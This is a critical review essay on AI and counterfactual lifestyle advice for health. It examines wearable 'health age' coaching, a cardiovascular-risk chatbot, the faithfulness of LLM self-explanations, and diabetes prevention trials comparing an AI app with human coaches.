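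Subramanian and Rahmani (2025), in *Personalized Counterfactual Framework*, simulated changes over a single day. They built a separate model for each of 20 college students who had worn Oura rings and Samsung watches for an average of 7.8 months during the 2020 lockdown. Because each student supplied little data, each model also used data from the three most similar students, weighted less heavily. The researchers looked for measurements that predicted changes the next day, then simulated scenarios such as high activity or poor sleep.

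The predicted responses varied widely between students, which the researchers consider a strength of the approach. Some of that variation may be error, since models fitted to small datasets would differ even if all the students responded alike. The median plausibility score was 0.96, but the score only measures whether simulated values stayed within realistic limits for the body. The simulation cuts off values beyond such limits at every step, so a high score was almost inevitable. Subramanian and Rahmani leave comparing the predictions with real changes in behaviour to future work.

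In the high-activity scenario, the students' activity score rose by 14.8 points on average. This is hard to interpret because the scenario appears to work by raising that score. Health age has a similar problem, because the coach can recommend changes to steps and sleep, which are also inputs to the health age formula. If a user goes from 6,000 to 7,000 steps a day, their health age falls by 0.61 years even if nothing else about them changes. SensorWM is needed only to project the rest of the gain, which comes through pulse and active minutes.

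### Effort measured by past variation

The system scores each candidate plan by dividing its projected gain by one plus the effort it requires:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{gain in health age}}{1 + E}, \qquad E = \sum_k \left(\frac{c_k - b_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

The gain is the difference between the week-twelve projections with the plan and with present habits. For each behaviour $k$, $b_k$ is the present level, $c_k$ is the target and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of up to 24 weeks of the user's past records. A change therefore counts as easy if the user's behaviour often varies by that much. To avoid enormous effort scores for people with very regular habits, the researchers set minimum values for $\sigma_k$ of 500 steps, 15 minutes of sleep and 10 minutes of cardio exercise.

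Here are two plans for two invented people who both average 6,000 steps a day. One is an office worker whose weekly average has a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. The other is a hospital porter who alternates between weeks on the wards at 9,000 steps a day and weeks at a desk at 3,000, which gives a standard deviation of 3,000. The gains include only the direct effect of steps on health age.

| Plan | Gain (years) | Effort, office worker | Score, office worker | Effort, porter | Score, porter |
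|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more steps | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 3,000 more steps | 1.83 | 9.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The office worker gets the smaller plan, which seems sensible. The porter gets the larger one, because the rule treats his variation as a sign that he can easily change. But his steps depend on the rota. To average 9,000, he would have to make up 6,000 steps a day in his desk weeks, which is about an hour's walking.

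Illness can distort the rule's estimate of effort in the same way. Suppose a woman walks 6,000 steps a day for 20 weeks and 500 a day during another four weeks in bed. Without the illness, her standard deviation would be at the minimum of 500, and walking 1,000 extra steps would have an effort of 4. With it, her standard deviation is about 2,000 and the effort drops to about 0.24, so the plan looks much easier because she was ill.

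The coach could also overestimate how hard a change would be. A retired man who takes the same walk every morning might happily go twice as far, but his regular habits make any increase look hard.

The rule also has a preferred size of change. If the gain is proportional to the change, then a change of $x$ standard deviations in one behaviour has a score proportional to

$$\frac{x}{1+x^2},$$

which is highest when $x = 1$. Among plans that only add steps, up to the limit of 9,000, the winner is therefore the one closest to a single standard deviation, however unhealthy the person is. For someone at the minimum, this means 500 extra steps a day, or about five minutes' walking. That may be a good way to begin, but the size of the change has nothing to do with how much exercise the person needs.

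Lee and colleagues give two examples. For one participant, the system chose a plan with a projected gain of 2.3 years out of a possible 2.9. For another, who they say had lower adherence capacity, it chose a plan with a projected gain of 1.3 years out of a possible 6.7. Adherence capacity was inferred from past records, since neither person had tried to follow a plan.

The researchers also instruct the language model to present users' best recorded figures as proof of what their bodies can do. This could be encouraging, but a peak from before an injury or a new heart condition is very little evidence of what someone can do now. Past variation is useful evidence of feasibility when the user caused it and could do so again. A watch cannot detect whether both are true, but the user usually knows. The researchers could easily have the system ask users what they are able to change, as Budde and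 colleagues do.

### The blinded review

Five certified lifestyle coaches and five doctors reviewed plans for 49 WEAR-ME participants from five groups, such as inactive people with short sleep. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two plans for each participant from the same wearable history. For one plan, the prompt also included the person's health age and up to three simulated options. The reviewers did not know which method had produced which plan.

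The coaches preferred the simulated plan in 175 of 245 comparisons (71.4%) and thought it more likely to produce long-term adherence in 174 (71.0%). They were predicting other people's behavior. None of the 49 participants received a plan, so the study did not measure adherence, which only a trial can do.

The totals also conceal large differences between the coaches:

| Coach | Preferred the simulated plan overall (of 49) | Expected better adherence from it (of 49) |
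|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 48 |
| 2 | 26 | 22 |
| 3 | 48 | 48 |
| 4 | 28 | 26 |
| 5 | 29 | 30 |

Two of the five coaches almost always chose the simulated plan for adherence. The other three chose it in 78 of 147 comparisons (53%), which is close to chance. Lee and colleagues also report that a majority of coaches expected better adherence from the simulated plan in 44 of the 49 cases (90%). But because two coaches nearly always favoured it, a majority needed only one of the other three. If those three had voted independently at their usual rates, at least one would have favoured it in about 90% of cases, almost exactly the reported result. A different five coaches might easily have produced a quite different total.

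It is also unclear what the coaches liked about the plans. The two sets differed most in how well they contrasted the benefits of change with carrying on as before. Coaches thought 73.5% of the simulated plans did this well, compared with 5.7% of the others. But only the simulated plans had projections to contrast, and only their prompt included an instruction to offer a choice of paths. Several reviewers praised being offered this choice in their comments. A third set of plans, with the same layout but invented numbers, would have shown whether the simulations themselves mattered.

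The coaches rated 98.8% of the simulated plans as realistic and not overwhelming, compared with 82.9% of the others. They also noted that the wearable data didn't cover work schedules, caring for relatives or access to places to exercise. One coach worried that a user could read "+1,000 steps per day" as an instruction to add another 1,000 steps every day, which would mean trying to walk an extra 14,000 steps a day by the end of the second week.

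The doctors judged the simulated plans to be within safe limits for exercise intensity in 243 of 245 ratings (99.2%), compared with 239 (97.6%) for the other plans, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result is reassuring about intensity, but intensity is only one source of harm. The prompts included age, sex, BMI and wearable data but no diagnoses or medicines, so the language model could not have adapted a walking plan for someone with a foot ulcer.

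The researchers also had Gemini judge plans for 2,613 participants. It chose the simulated plans in 98.2% of its votes, while the coaches chose them in 71% of theirs, so Gemini looks like a poor substitute for the coaches. It was instructed to accept clearly presented projections as legitimate, and it gave the simulated plans nearly full marks on all 12 criteria.

### Redundant steps and optimistic projections

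The reviewers identified two recurring faults. Some plans set higher step targets for people who already walked 10,000 to 14,000 steps a day, when their main problem was short sleep. Lee and colleagues explain that they capped sleep targets at nine hours but did not cap steps, because extra steps could still improve the projected pulse and active minutes. These users had also exceeded 16,000 steps at their peak, which made higher targets look achievable.

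The health-age formula may also have contributed. Participants in this group slept 6.2 hours on average, which the formula treats as no worse than 8. For a typical member, neither more sleep nor more steps would lower health age directly, so the ranking depended on SensorWM's projections for pulse and active minutes. To make the coach rank sleep first, a designer would have to change the formula as well as cap the steps.

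The other fault was that some plans were too optimistic, projecting that inactive people with short sleep and a high BMI would lower their health age by four to five years within twelve weeks. One doctor thought this unlikely for a severely unfit patient who only slept 30 minutes longer or walked a little more. The doctors rated 76% of the simulated plans for this group as biologically plausible, against 82% of the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that they need to limit how fast the projected body can adapt.

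Slower adaptation would not solve the whole problem, because much of the drop in health age is calculated directly from the extra steps and sleep. The reviewed members of this group average about 3,400 steps a day and 5.3 hours of sleep. For someone at those levels, walking 3,000 more steps a day and sleeping half an hour longer would lower their health age by 2.6 years with the weights and 4.7 years without them, even if their pulse did not change.

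The reviewed plans seem to have used the version without weights. The researchers used that version to sort participants into groups, and it fits the health ages in the plans. For the inactive group with short sleep, health age in the plans averaged 8.0 years above actual age. The group's average steps, sleep and pulse would give a gap of about 7.8 years without the weights and 4.4 with them.

Active minutes may have been missing too. The ten reviewed participants with the healthiest habits walked about 13,100 steps a day, and their health age averaged 1.2 years below their actual age. Without weights, their steps alone would account for 1.3 years, leaving nothing for active minutes. Yet the larger group they came from averaged 5.0 years below. One possible explanation is a confusion of units, because the prompts list active minutes per day while the formula requires minutes per week. Such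 an error could make a very active person's health age almost four years too high.

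## How people respond to counterfactual advice about heart disease and diabetes

For *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya and colleagues built a chatbot that explains how a patient could lower a predicted risk of cardiovascular disease. They let 34 people try it and recorded how they used it and what they thought of it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, lifestyle coaches rated plans by guessing how other people would respond to them.

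### From a changed number to a list of steps

A neural network scores the patient's risk from 0 to 100. DiCE, the counterfactual program that Lenatti and GlyTwin's developers used for comparison, then searches for changes to modifiable features that would lower the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo turns the result into written advice and answers questions about it. Charts next to the chat compare the patient's measurements with recommended ranges, and users can alter a value to see how the score changes.

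DiCE on its own might return a BMI of 27 instead of 31. For a woman 1.65 metres tall, that means losing about 11 kilograms, but the output doesn't explain how. The language model can suggest meals and exercises, give reasons for them, and offer alternatives if she mentions bad knees. Participants liked this, and one described the suggestions as "backed by steps that you can actually take".

Habets and Coninx (2025), in *A Goal-Based Approach for Persuasive Health-Behaviour Recommender Systems*, point out that a person may know that eating less leads to weight loss and still doubt that they can do it. Someone with high blood pressure who is focused on losing weight may also ignore advice about salt. A search over medical measurements cannot account for either problem, but a conversation about the patient's circumstances might reveal both. Habets and Coninx have not yet tested their proposals.

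The risk score is less impressive than the conversation. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained the network on a public dataset of about 320,000 respondents to an American health survey, which asks whether people have ever had coronary heart disease or a heart attack. A high score therefore means a patient resembles people who already have heart disease. The researchers report an accuracy of 91.4%, but about 91% of people in the dataset have no heart disease. Unless they rebalanced the data, a model that always predicted no heart disease would have been about as accurate.

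One participant described getting a summary of ways to "fix my walking ability" to reduce the risk. Heart disease can make walking difficult, so this may be like the cough drops example, where treating a symptom lowers the predicted risk. Exercise that helps someone walk better might also help their heart, but the lower prediction isn't evidence of that.

### 34 people in the role of patients

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited participants from heart disease groups on Facebook and Reddit and from a Pilates studio in Leuven. They wanted people who knew about cardiovascular disease from a patient's perspective, but they do not report how many had it. The average age was 28. In an online session of about 45 minutes, each participant played a patient whose record came from the survey data, so the advice did not concern the participant's own health.

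Bhattacharya and colleagues compared 14 novices, who had little or no experience of chatbots, with 20 "informed" users who had used them before. Both groups had the same chatbot, and nobody in the main study received DiCE's suggestions without it, so the results cannot show how much the chatbot helped. They recommend a larger study that compares DiCE's suggestions with and without the chatbot.

Most participants completed the three tasks:

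| Task | Successful (of 34) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the patient's risk score | 28 | 2 minutes |
| Find ways to lower it | 32 | 3 minutes |
| Find the effect of a change, such as drinking less | 30 | 2 minutes |

The informed users scored about 19% higher on these tasks, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also gave higher ratings for how well they understood the advice and how easy it was to act on, but chance could explain those differences. Novices trusted the chatbot about as much as informed users did.

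Informed users and novices differed more in how they checked the advice. Thirteen of the 20 informed users checked it against the charts, compared with four of the 14 novices. Informed users also asked more follow-up questions, and one tested the chatbot by asking about ballpoint pens. Novices were more likely to thank the chatbot and agree with it. One novice replied, "I will try to follow these instructions", although they were for an imaginary patient.

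Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on the chatbot too much, but they did not measure this. They could have done so by including some bad recommendations and counting how many people accepted them.

Participants reported little effort or frustration, though they rated the time demands somewhat higher. In an earlier test with four people, the main difficulty had been knowing how to start a conversation. The researchers then added suggested opening questions, but only four of the 34 participants used them.

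The study did not follow anyone afterwards or measure any change in diet, exercise or medication. It is evidence that people can get advice from such a chatbot and mostly find it clear.

### When the text goes beyond the model

The chatbot's practical steps come from the language model. DiCE can show that a BMI of 27 lowers the score, but the neural network has no input for swimming or eating smaller dinners. Suppose the score falls from 62 to 45 at the lower BMI, and the chatbot suggests swimming twice a week to reach it. A patient could easily conclude that two swims a week will take 17 points off her risk. The numbers would all be correct, but nobody would have estimated the effect of swimming.

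The language model can also get a number wrong or invent a reason for a recommendation. Bhattacharya and colleagues tried to prevent this with detailed instructions and a second check, in which a language model judges whether each recommendation is practical. They found no invented or harmful replies in the 34 conversation histories, but a fault that affects one conversation in 50 would have about an even chance of never appearing in a sample that small.

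Salimi and colleagues preferred fixed sentence templates for this reason. Their program inserts the feature and its target value into a prewritten sentence, so it cannot introduce a different target. But a template cannot respond to a patient who says the advice is impossible.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A person can also ask a chatbot, instead of a separate risk model, to assess their risk, then ask what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how well this works with seven language models. One of their three datasets, on heart disease, contained 1,936 imaginary people covering every combination of selected values for age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol.

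Each model first classified everyone in the dataset, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would flip each answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and had it classify the altered person in a new conversation.

With no further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that flipped their answers but were much larger than necessary. On the heart disease data, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the full range of the dataset. In about a third of cases, it chose one of the dataset's extremes. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to propose changes that were too small. Only around 40% of o3's changes then worked, though those that did were close to the minimum. Across the seven models, between 10% and 19% of answers on the heart disease data were exactly the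 smallest sufficient change.

A patient who asks how little they need to do could therefore get a blood pressure target that the same chatbot would still class as high risk. A larger change is not necessarily worse for health, and Lenatti and colleagues deliberately made their targets more demanding. But they had data on who developed diabetes to justify this, and there is no such justification for a language model's choice of the lowest available blood pressure.

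Arithmetic does not seem to be the difficulty, since o3 made no mistakes on the house price data when asked which of four houses was closest to a fifth house by the same distance measure. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues also read 30 of a DeepSeek model's reasoning transcripts. The model compared distances correctly but treated the classifier as some other system, without reasoning about how it would answer itself. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate on a house price dataset only from 21% to 23%.

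Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models of different sizes on film reviews and logical relations between sentences. The share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to first identify the reasons for its answer made its counterfactuals seem more sensible to people, but often made them less likely to change the answer.

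Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other language models predict that model's answer for a similar person. They studied 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that included heart disease and diabetes. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, so they contain real information. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer (6% to 9% for the commercial models that the researchers list), and a patient would have trouble telling which ones were misleading.

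*Show Me How* avoids part of this problem because DiCE tests each counterfactual on the neural network. The language model doesn't have to predict its own decisions, although it can still misreport the result.

### Who decides what is easy

*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes the diabetes risk dashboard from which the chatbot developed. The dashboard also used DiCE, but presented the results as prewritten sentences. For example, it recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day instead of advising a patient to raise physical activity from "low" to "moderate".

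The dashboard labelled each recommendation easy or difficult. For measurements such as BMI, any change of up to 10% counted as easy. The target for the 55-year-old man in Lenatti's study would therefore be labelled easy, although he would have to lose 9% of his weight. Moving up one category of physical activity also counted as easy for everybody, including a patient who could barely walk.

Eleven health professionals tried an early version, and several found the recommendations too general. They wanted information about diet and current medication, which the model did not use. The researchers then tested a working version online with 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes. All the professionals and 45 of the patients could suggest suitable actions for a sample patient. But 22 patients gave a correct answer without an adequate reason, and patients over 50 had particular difficulty.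 People who know what to do but not why may struggle to adapt the advice when their circumstances change.

Of the 51 patients, 48 responded positively when asked about their motivation to use the dashboard. Their answers are weak evidence that people at risk would exercise more, because the question was not about exercise and the patients already had the disease whose onset the dashboard predicted.

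Salimi and colleagues asked people directly whether recommendations were feasible. After excluding six who failed an attention check, they had 54 participants, divided among health, education and finance. In each field, one group saw explanations that treated every feature as changeable. The other saw explanations that presented only changeable features as advice and described the rest as contributing factors. Participants rated the second kind significantly more feasible in all three fields.

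The second kind of explanation could easily do better in this comparison, because the first kind included advice to a heart patient to reduce her age. Even with the second kind, one participant wanted suggestions for how the patient could lower her resting blood pressure. Participants were also judging what somebody else could do, so they could spot an impossible change but could not know whether the patient could afford a gym or had time to cook.

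Researchers also cannot assume that people prefer the smallest change. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that participants preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. The main study, with 41 people, concerned credit applications, so preferences about diet or exercise could be quite different.

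### Predicting whether someone will take a walk

CAPABLE, a European project for people with cancer, has an app that suggests activities such as walking or meditation to improve wellbeing. In *Personalising Digital Health Behaviour Change Interventions using Machine Learning and Domain Knowledge*, Lisowska, Wilk and Peleg (2023) proposed using a model to predict whether a patient will do the suggested activity, then using DiCE to find a change that would make the model predict that they will.

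In one example, John is 67, tired and stressed, and the model predicts that he will not take a 45-minute brisk walk. The search can change the suggestion but not his age or mood. It finds that he would probably go if the walk were 30 minutes long or slower.

The underlying theory is that a person acts when

$$M \times A \times T > \theta,$$

where $M$ is motivation, $A$ is ability, $T$ is the strength of the prompt and $\theta$ is a threshold that varies between people. Each of the first three runs from 0 to 4 in the simulation. Suppose John has a motivation of 3, an ability of 2 and a prompt of 2, giving 12, and his threshold is 15. If a shorter walk raises his ability to 3, the product rises to 18 and he goes.

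A disease model predicts whether John would be healthier if he walked, while CAPABLE's model predicts whether he will walk. Its search doesn't require the walk to be long enough to be useful, so it could reduce the suggestion to a walk around the living room. Lisowska and colleagues argue that doing a simplified activity regularly is better than not doing it at all, which is reasonable up to a point. A designer could combine the approaches by setting a minimum useful amount of activity and searching for the way of meeting it that the patient is most likely to accept.

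Lisowska and colleagues simulated all the patients and assumed that the app would learn once a day, for at most a month, whether a patient had done the activity. For a fairly receptive patient, the model needed about 30 days of data to reach an F1 score of roughly 0.7, where 1 is perfect. It learned poorly about patients who almost never acted, who presumably most need a better suggestion, and about those who almost always acted, because in both cases it had too few examples of the opposite behavior.

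Adding more patients did not reliably improve predictions. A mostly receptive simulated group of 10 gave better predictions than a less receptive group of 100. The researchers therefore proposed predicting motivation, ability and the strength of the prompt first. The simulation supplied those values, but a real app would have to infer them from questionnaires or from how patients used it.

Lisowska and colleagues also wrote the rules for how simulated patients respond, so the results are not evidence that shorter walks get real patients moving. In real records, short walks could even be associated with staying at home if the app offered them mainly to exhausted patients. But behaviour has a big advantage over disease as an outcome because researchers can observe it the same day. They could randomly offer some patients the shorter walk and know within weeks whether more of them went.

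### Measuring what people do

People can understand advice, like it and intend to follow it without changing anything. In one trial, *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* (2016), 569 healthy middle-aged adults in England received standard lifestyle advice. Two of the three groups also received a personal estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes, based on either their genes or other characteristics. After eight weeks, neither estimate had a significant effect on objectively measured physical activity. For the genetic estimate, the confidence interval excluded an increase as large as the one the trial was designed to detect.

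Those participants received risk estimates, not counterfactuals, and a specific action might motivate people more than a percentage. A conversation could also help. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested one with real wearable data, randomly assigning 54 people to use an exercise app with or without a language-model coach for four weeks. People with the coach came to believe more strongly that exercise was doing them good, enjoyed it more, and spent over five times as long in the app. Activity increased in both groups, and the number of people meeting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled, but activity did not clearly increase more with the coach.

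The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Jörke and colleagues suggest that the change in attitudes might matter later, but four weeks was too short to test this. Without the comparison group, they might well have attributed the extra exercise to the coach.

A convincing study of counterfactual advice would need patients to use their own records and be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first would get ordinary lifestyle advice, the second a chatbot without counterfactuals, and the third the same chatbot with them. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the counterfactuals from the effect of having a chatbot to talk to.

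Researchers would have to save each recommendation and check it against the model's output, then measure whether the patient followed it. They could measure walking with an activity monitor and tablet use with pharmacy records. They should also ask patients why they did not start or why they stopped, and count injuries and episodes of hypoglycaemia. Measuring blood pressure or HbA1c would help show whether the changes were large enough to matter. A few weeks would be enough to see whether people start, but it takes much longer to see whether they continue.

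## Whether people make the change and keep it up: diabetes programmes with and without AI

The studies of chatbots and dashboards ended too early to show whether anyone kept up a change in diet or exercise. Researchers have followed people in diabetes prevention programmes for much longer, in one case for more than 20 years. These programmes do not use counterfactuals, but they aim for changes that counterfactual tools often recommend, mainly losing weight and being more active. Their results are a good guide to how much change is realistic.

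### Seven per cent of body weight and 150 minutes a week

The Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP), whose average results Lenatti used in a simulation, recruited 3,234 American adults between 1996 and 1999. They had raised blood glucose but not diabetes, and their average BMI was 34. The researchers randomly assigned them to a lifestyle programme, metformin or placebo tablets. *Reduction in the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes with Lifestyle Intervention* (Knowler, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

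The lifestyle group's goals were to lose at least 7% of their weight and keep it off, and to spend at least 150 minutes a week on activity such as brisk walking. For a participant of average weight, 7% was 6.6 kilograms, or about 2.4 BMI points, whereas Lenatti's causal targets were reductions of 11 to 12 points.

In the first 24 weeks, a case manager taught each participant 16 one-to-one lessons on diet, exercise and changing habits, adapted to the person. After that, they usually met once a month, and there were also group sessions. Even with this much help, only half the group had met the goal of losing 7% of their weight by week 24, and only 38% met it at their most recent visit, after an average follow-up of 2.8 years. The share who met the activity goal, according to their own logs, fell from 74% to 58% over the same period.

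Most people were therefore missing the weight goal by the end, but the programme still reduced new cases of diabetes by 58% compared with placebo, while metformin reduced them by 31%. The lifestyle group lost 5.6 kilograms on average, the metformin group 2.1 and the placebo group 0.1. Everett and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Approach for Fully Automated, Personalized Health Coaching*, cite a later DPP analysis in which each kilogram lost in the lifestyle group was associated with a 16% lower risk. People who lost more may have differed in other ways, but those who got halfway to the goal probably benefited too. A counterfactual search could miss such partial benefits because it counts only changes that flip the prediction.

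An estimated 28.9% of people on placebo and 14.4% of those in the lifestyle programme developed diabetes within three years. If the programme caused no cases of diabetes, then of every 100 people in it, about 71 would have avoided diabetes anyway, 14 developed it despite the programme, and 15 avoided it because of the programme, though we cannot identify those 15 from the trial.

The placebo group also received advice, in the form of written information and a yearly session of 20 to 30 minutes in which staff encouraged them to eat better, lose weight and be more active. This advice is closer to what a counterfactual tool offers than the lifestyle programme is, and it led to almost no weight loss. Advice based on a patient's own data might work better, though personal risk estimates did not noticeably increase activity in the 2016 English trial.

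After a year, the placebo group reported eating 249 fewer kilocalories a day than before. They had hardly lost any weight, so many of them had probably underestimated what they ate. An app that relied on users' own food records to check whether they were following its advice could also underestimate what they ate.

The programme was reasonably safe for the people in it. Muscle and joint symptoms were somewhat more common than with placebo (24.1 against 21.1 events per 100 person-years), and hospital admissions were about equally common. But the researchers excluded people whose illnesses could seriously limit their ability to take part, so the result is weak evidence that the programme would be safe for a patient with a foot ulcer or heart failure.

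### Twenty years of follow-up

The researchers stopped the comparison in 2001, a year early, because the benefit was already clear. They then offered everybody the lifestyle lessons in groups, without the individual problem-solving. From 2002, all participants could attend a session every three months, and the original lifestyle group could also attend two short courses a year.

Attendance at the quarterly sessions averaged only 18% in the original lifestyle group, according to Knowler, Fowler and colleagues (2009), in *10-year follow-up of diabetes incidence and weight loss*. That group had lost an average of 7 kilograms by the end of the first year, but after ten years it was only about 2 kilograms below its starting weight on average. The metformin group kept off most of the 2.5 kilograms it had lost, so by then the two groups had lost similar amounts.

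New cases of diabetes followed a different course from weight:

| | Lifestyle | Metformin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100 person-years, original trial | 4.8 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| New cases per 100 person-years, follow-up from 2002 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Reduction over 10 years compared with placebo | 34% | 18% | |
| Reduction over 21 years compared with placebo | 24% | 17% | |

The rate in the lifestyle group rose only slightly while people regained weight. The three groups became similar mainly because the rate halved in the former placebo group. The researchers think the group lessons probably helped, although the placebo group lost much less weight with these lessons than the lifestyle group had lost in the original trial. Another possible explanation is that the most susceptible people in the placebo group had already developed diabetes. The researchers doubt this, partly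 because the rate did not fall in the lifestyle group or in the control group of a similar Finnish trial.

Before these results, researchers had estimated, by projecting the trial's early rates forward, that the lifestyle programme would delay diabetes by 11 years. The delay over the first ten years was about four years. Most of the shortfall came from improvement in the placebo group, so it does not measure how much benefit people lost by regaining weight. The shortfall still illustrates the danger of projecting the effects of a lifestyle change well beyond the observed period, even with data from a large randomised trial.

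The 21-year figures come from Knowler, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term effects and effect heterogeneity of lifestyle and metformin interventions*. The lifestyle group gained a median of 3.5 years without diabetes and the metformin group 2.5 years, and most of this benefit seems to come from large effects during the original trial. The Finnish trial also suggests that a few years of effort can have lasting benefits. In the three years after its four-year programme ended, participants still had 39% fewer new cases than the control group. So people who lose weight for a few years and then regain most of it may still delay diabetes.

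Delaying diabetes has not clearly prevented its complications. *The Diabetes Prevention Program and Its Outcomes Study*, an overview of the research, reports that the original treatments had no significant long-term effect on heart disease or on damage to small blood vessels, which can affect the eyes and kidneys. A newer analysis by Marcel Salive and colleagues is more favourable. It covered 1,173 participants who were on Medicare (the American health insurance scheme for older people) in 2021. According to the American College of Cardiology's *21-Year DPP Follow-Up* (2026), 72% of the lifestyle group had at least three of 15 chronic conditions, compared with 81% of both the metformin and placebo groups. After adjustment, the lifestyle group's risk of having two or more conditions was 21% lower than the placebo group's, while metformin had no significant effect.

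The 1,173 people counted were only about a third of the original participants, and they had to be alive and on Medicare, so the groups may have been less comparable than when the trial began. Still, this benefit matters more to patients than a glucose reading does.

### An app in place of the coach

Few Americans who could benefit from a diabetes prevention programme attend one. Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, count 2,147 officially recognised programmes in the United States, about one for every 45,000 adults with prediabetes. Only about 15% of rural counties have a programme. About 35% of people whose doctors refer them take part. The others may live too far away, have clashing schedules, be short of money or lack motivation.

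An app could remove several of these obstacles. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues tested one called Sweetch in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025). The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). The researchers randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and a high BMI either to the app or to a recognised programme with human coaches. The human programme had 16 weekly remote sessions, then sessions every two to four weeks for the rest of the year.

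Sweetch comes with a digital scale and has no human coach. It uses data such as weight, movement, location and calendar entries to decide what to suggest and when. For example, it might treat a full calendar as the reason somebody isn't exercising and choose a message to suit. It then checks whether the person acted on the message and adjusts later ones, a method called reinforcement learning. The app can therefore learn that a suggestion isn't working, a problem that counterfactual tools mostly don't address. It does not estimate how a suggested walk would affect that person's risk of diabetes.

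The main outcome, measured after 12 months, came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. To succeed, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a blood test reflecting average glucose over roughly the previous three months, below the diabetic threshold of 6.5% throughout. They also had to do at least one of the following:

- lose at least 5% of their weight
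- lose at least 4% and average at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points

The overall results were almost identical. The separate figures below come from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review by Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026).

| | App | Human coach |
|---|---|---|
| Met the main outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
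| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and averaged 150 active minutes | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

More people started and completed the app programme than the human-led one, but this did not lead to better results. The difference in how many people start might be larger in ordinary practice. The researchers paused the trial whenever no human-led course was due to begin within 30 days, to keep the two groups' timing similar. Outside the trial, patients could have to wait longer for a course and lose interest.

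The activity goal was easy for this group to meet. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed 151 of the app users, whose median activity at the start was already 250 minutes a week, as measured by a wrist monitor. More than half could have met the 150-minute goal without being any more active than before.

Participants opened the app on a median of 98 days out of 330, and less often as the year went on. The third who used it most had about 2.6 times the odds of meeting the main outcome compared with the third who used it least. Lalani and colleagues warn against concluding that the app caused this difference. More motivated people may both use the app more and lose more weight, and people who are losing weight may enjoy opening an app that shows their progress.

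Half of the 128 survey respondents said the digital scale had helped them, and slightly fewer chose weight and activity tracking. Only 29% chose the notifications, where most of the personalisation happens. Weighing yourself regularly doesn't require AI. The survey can't show how much the AI contributed, because people may not notice which prompts influenced them, but it suggests that a simpler app might have done about as well.

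A study in India by Ekwunife and colleagues compared AI-personalised messages with standard ones more directly. Its 1,048 participants received two WhatsApp messages a week for six months. The researchers report that personalisation made no difference to BMI or to the odds of exercising for 30 minutes a day. They did not assign people at random, and two messages a week may be too few for personalisation to matter.

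### What non-inferiority means

Mathioudakis and colleagues designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The margin here was 15 percentage points. With $p_A$ for the success rate with the app and $p_H$ for the rate with human coaches, the app passes if

$$p_A - p_H - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{183} + \frac{p_H(1-p_H)}{185}} > -0.15.$$

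The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 183 and 185 are the sizes of the two groups. With the trial's results, the left side is $-0.002 - 0.080 = -0.082$, which comfortably meets the condition. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the app's success rate is no more than about 8 percentage points below the human coaches' rate.

This is weaker than showing that the two are equally good. If human coaches help 32% of people succeed, a difference of 8 points would mean the app helps 24%, a quarter fewer. The margin was also generous, since the app would still have passed with 46 successes (25%) instead of 58.

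The result also doesn't show that either programme worked, because the trial had no group without a programme. Some people lose weight on their own, and a fall of 0.2 points in HbA1c is small enough that ordinary variation in the test could account for some of the successes. The review *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a six-month trial of Alive-PD, an older automated programme, in which average HbA1c fell by 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 points with usual care. If participants in the newer trial would have had a fall similar to the usual-care group's without any programme, many would have met the HbA1c criterion anyway.

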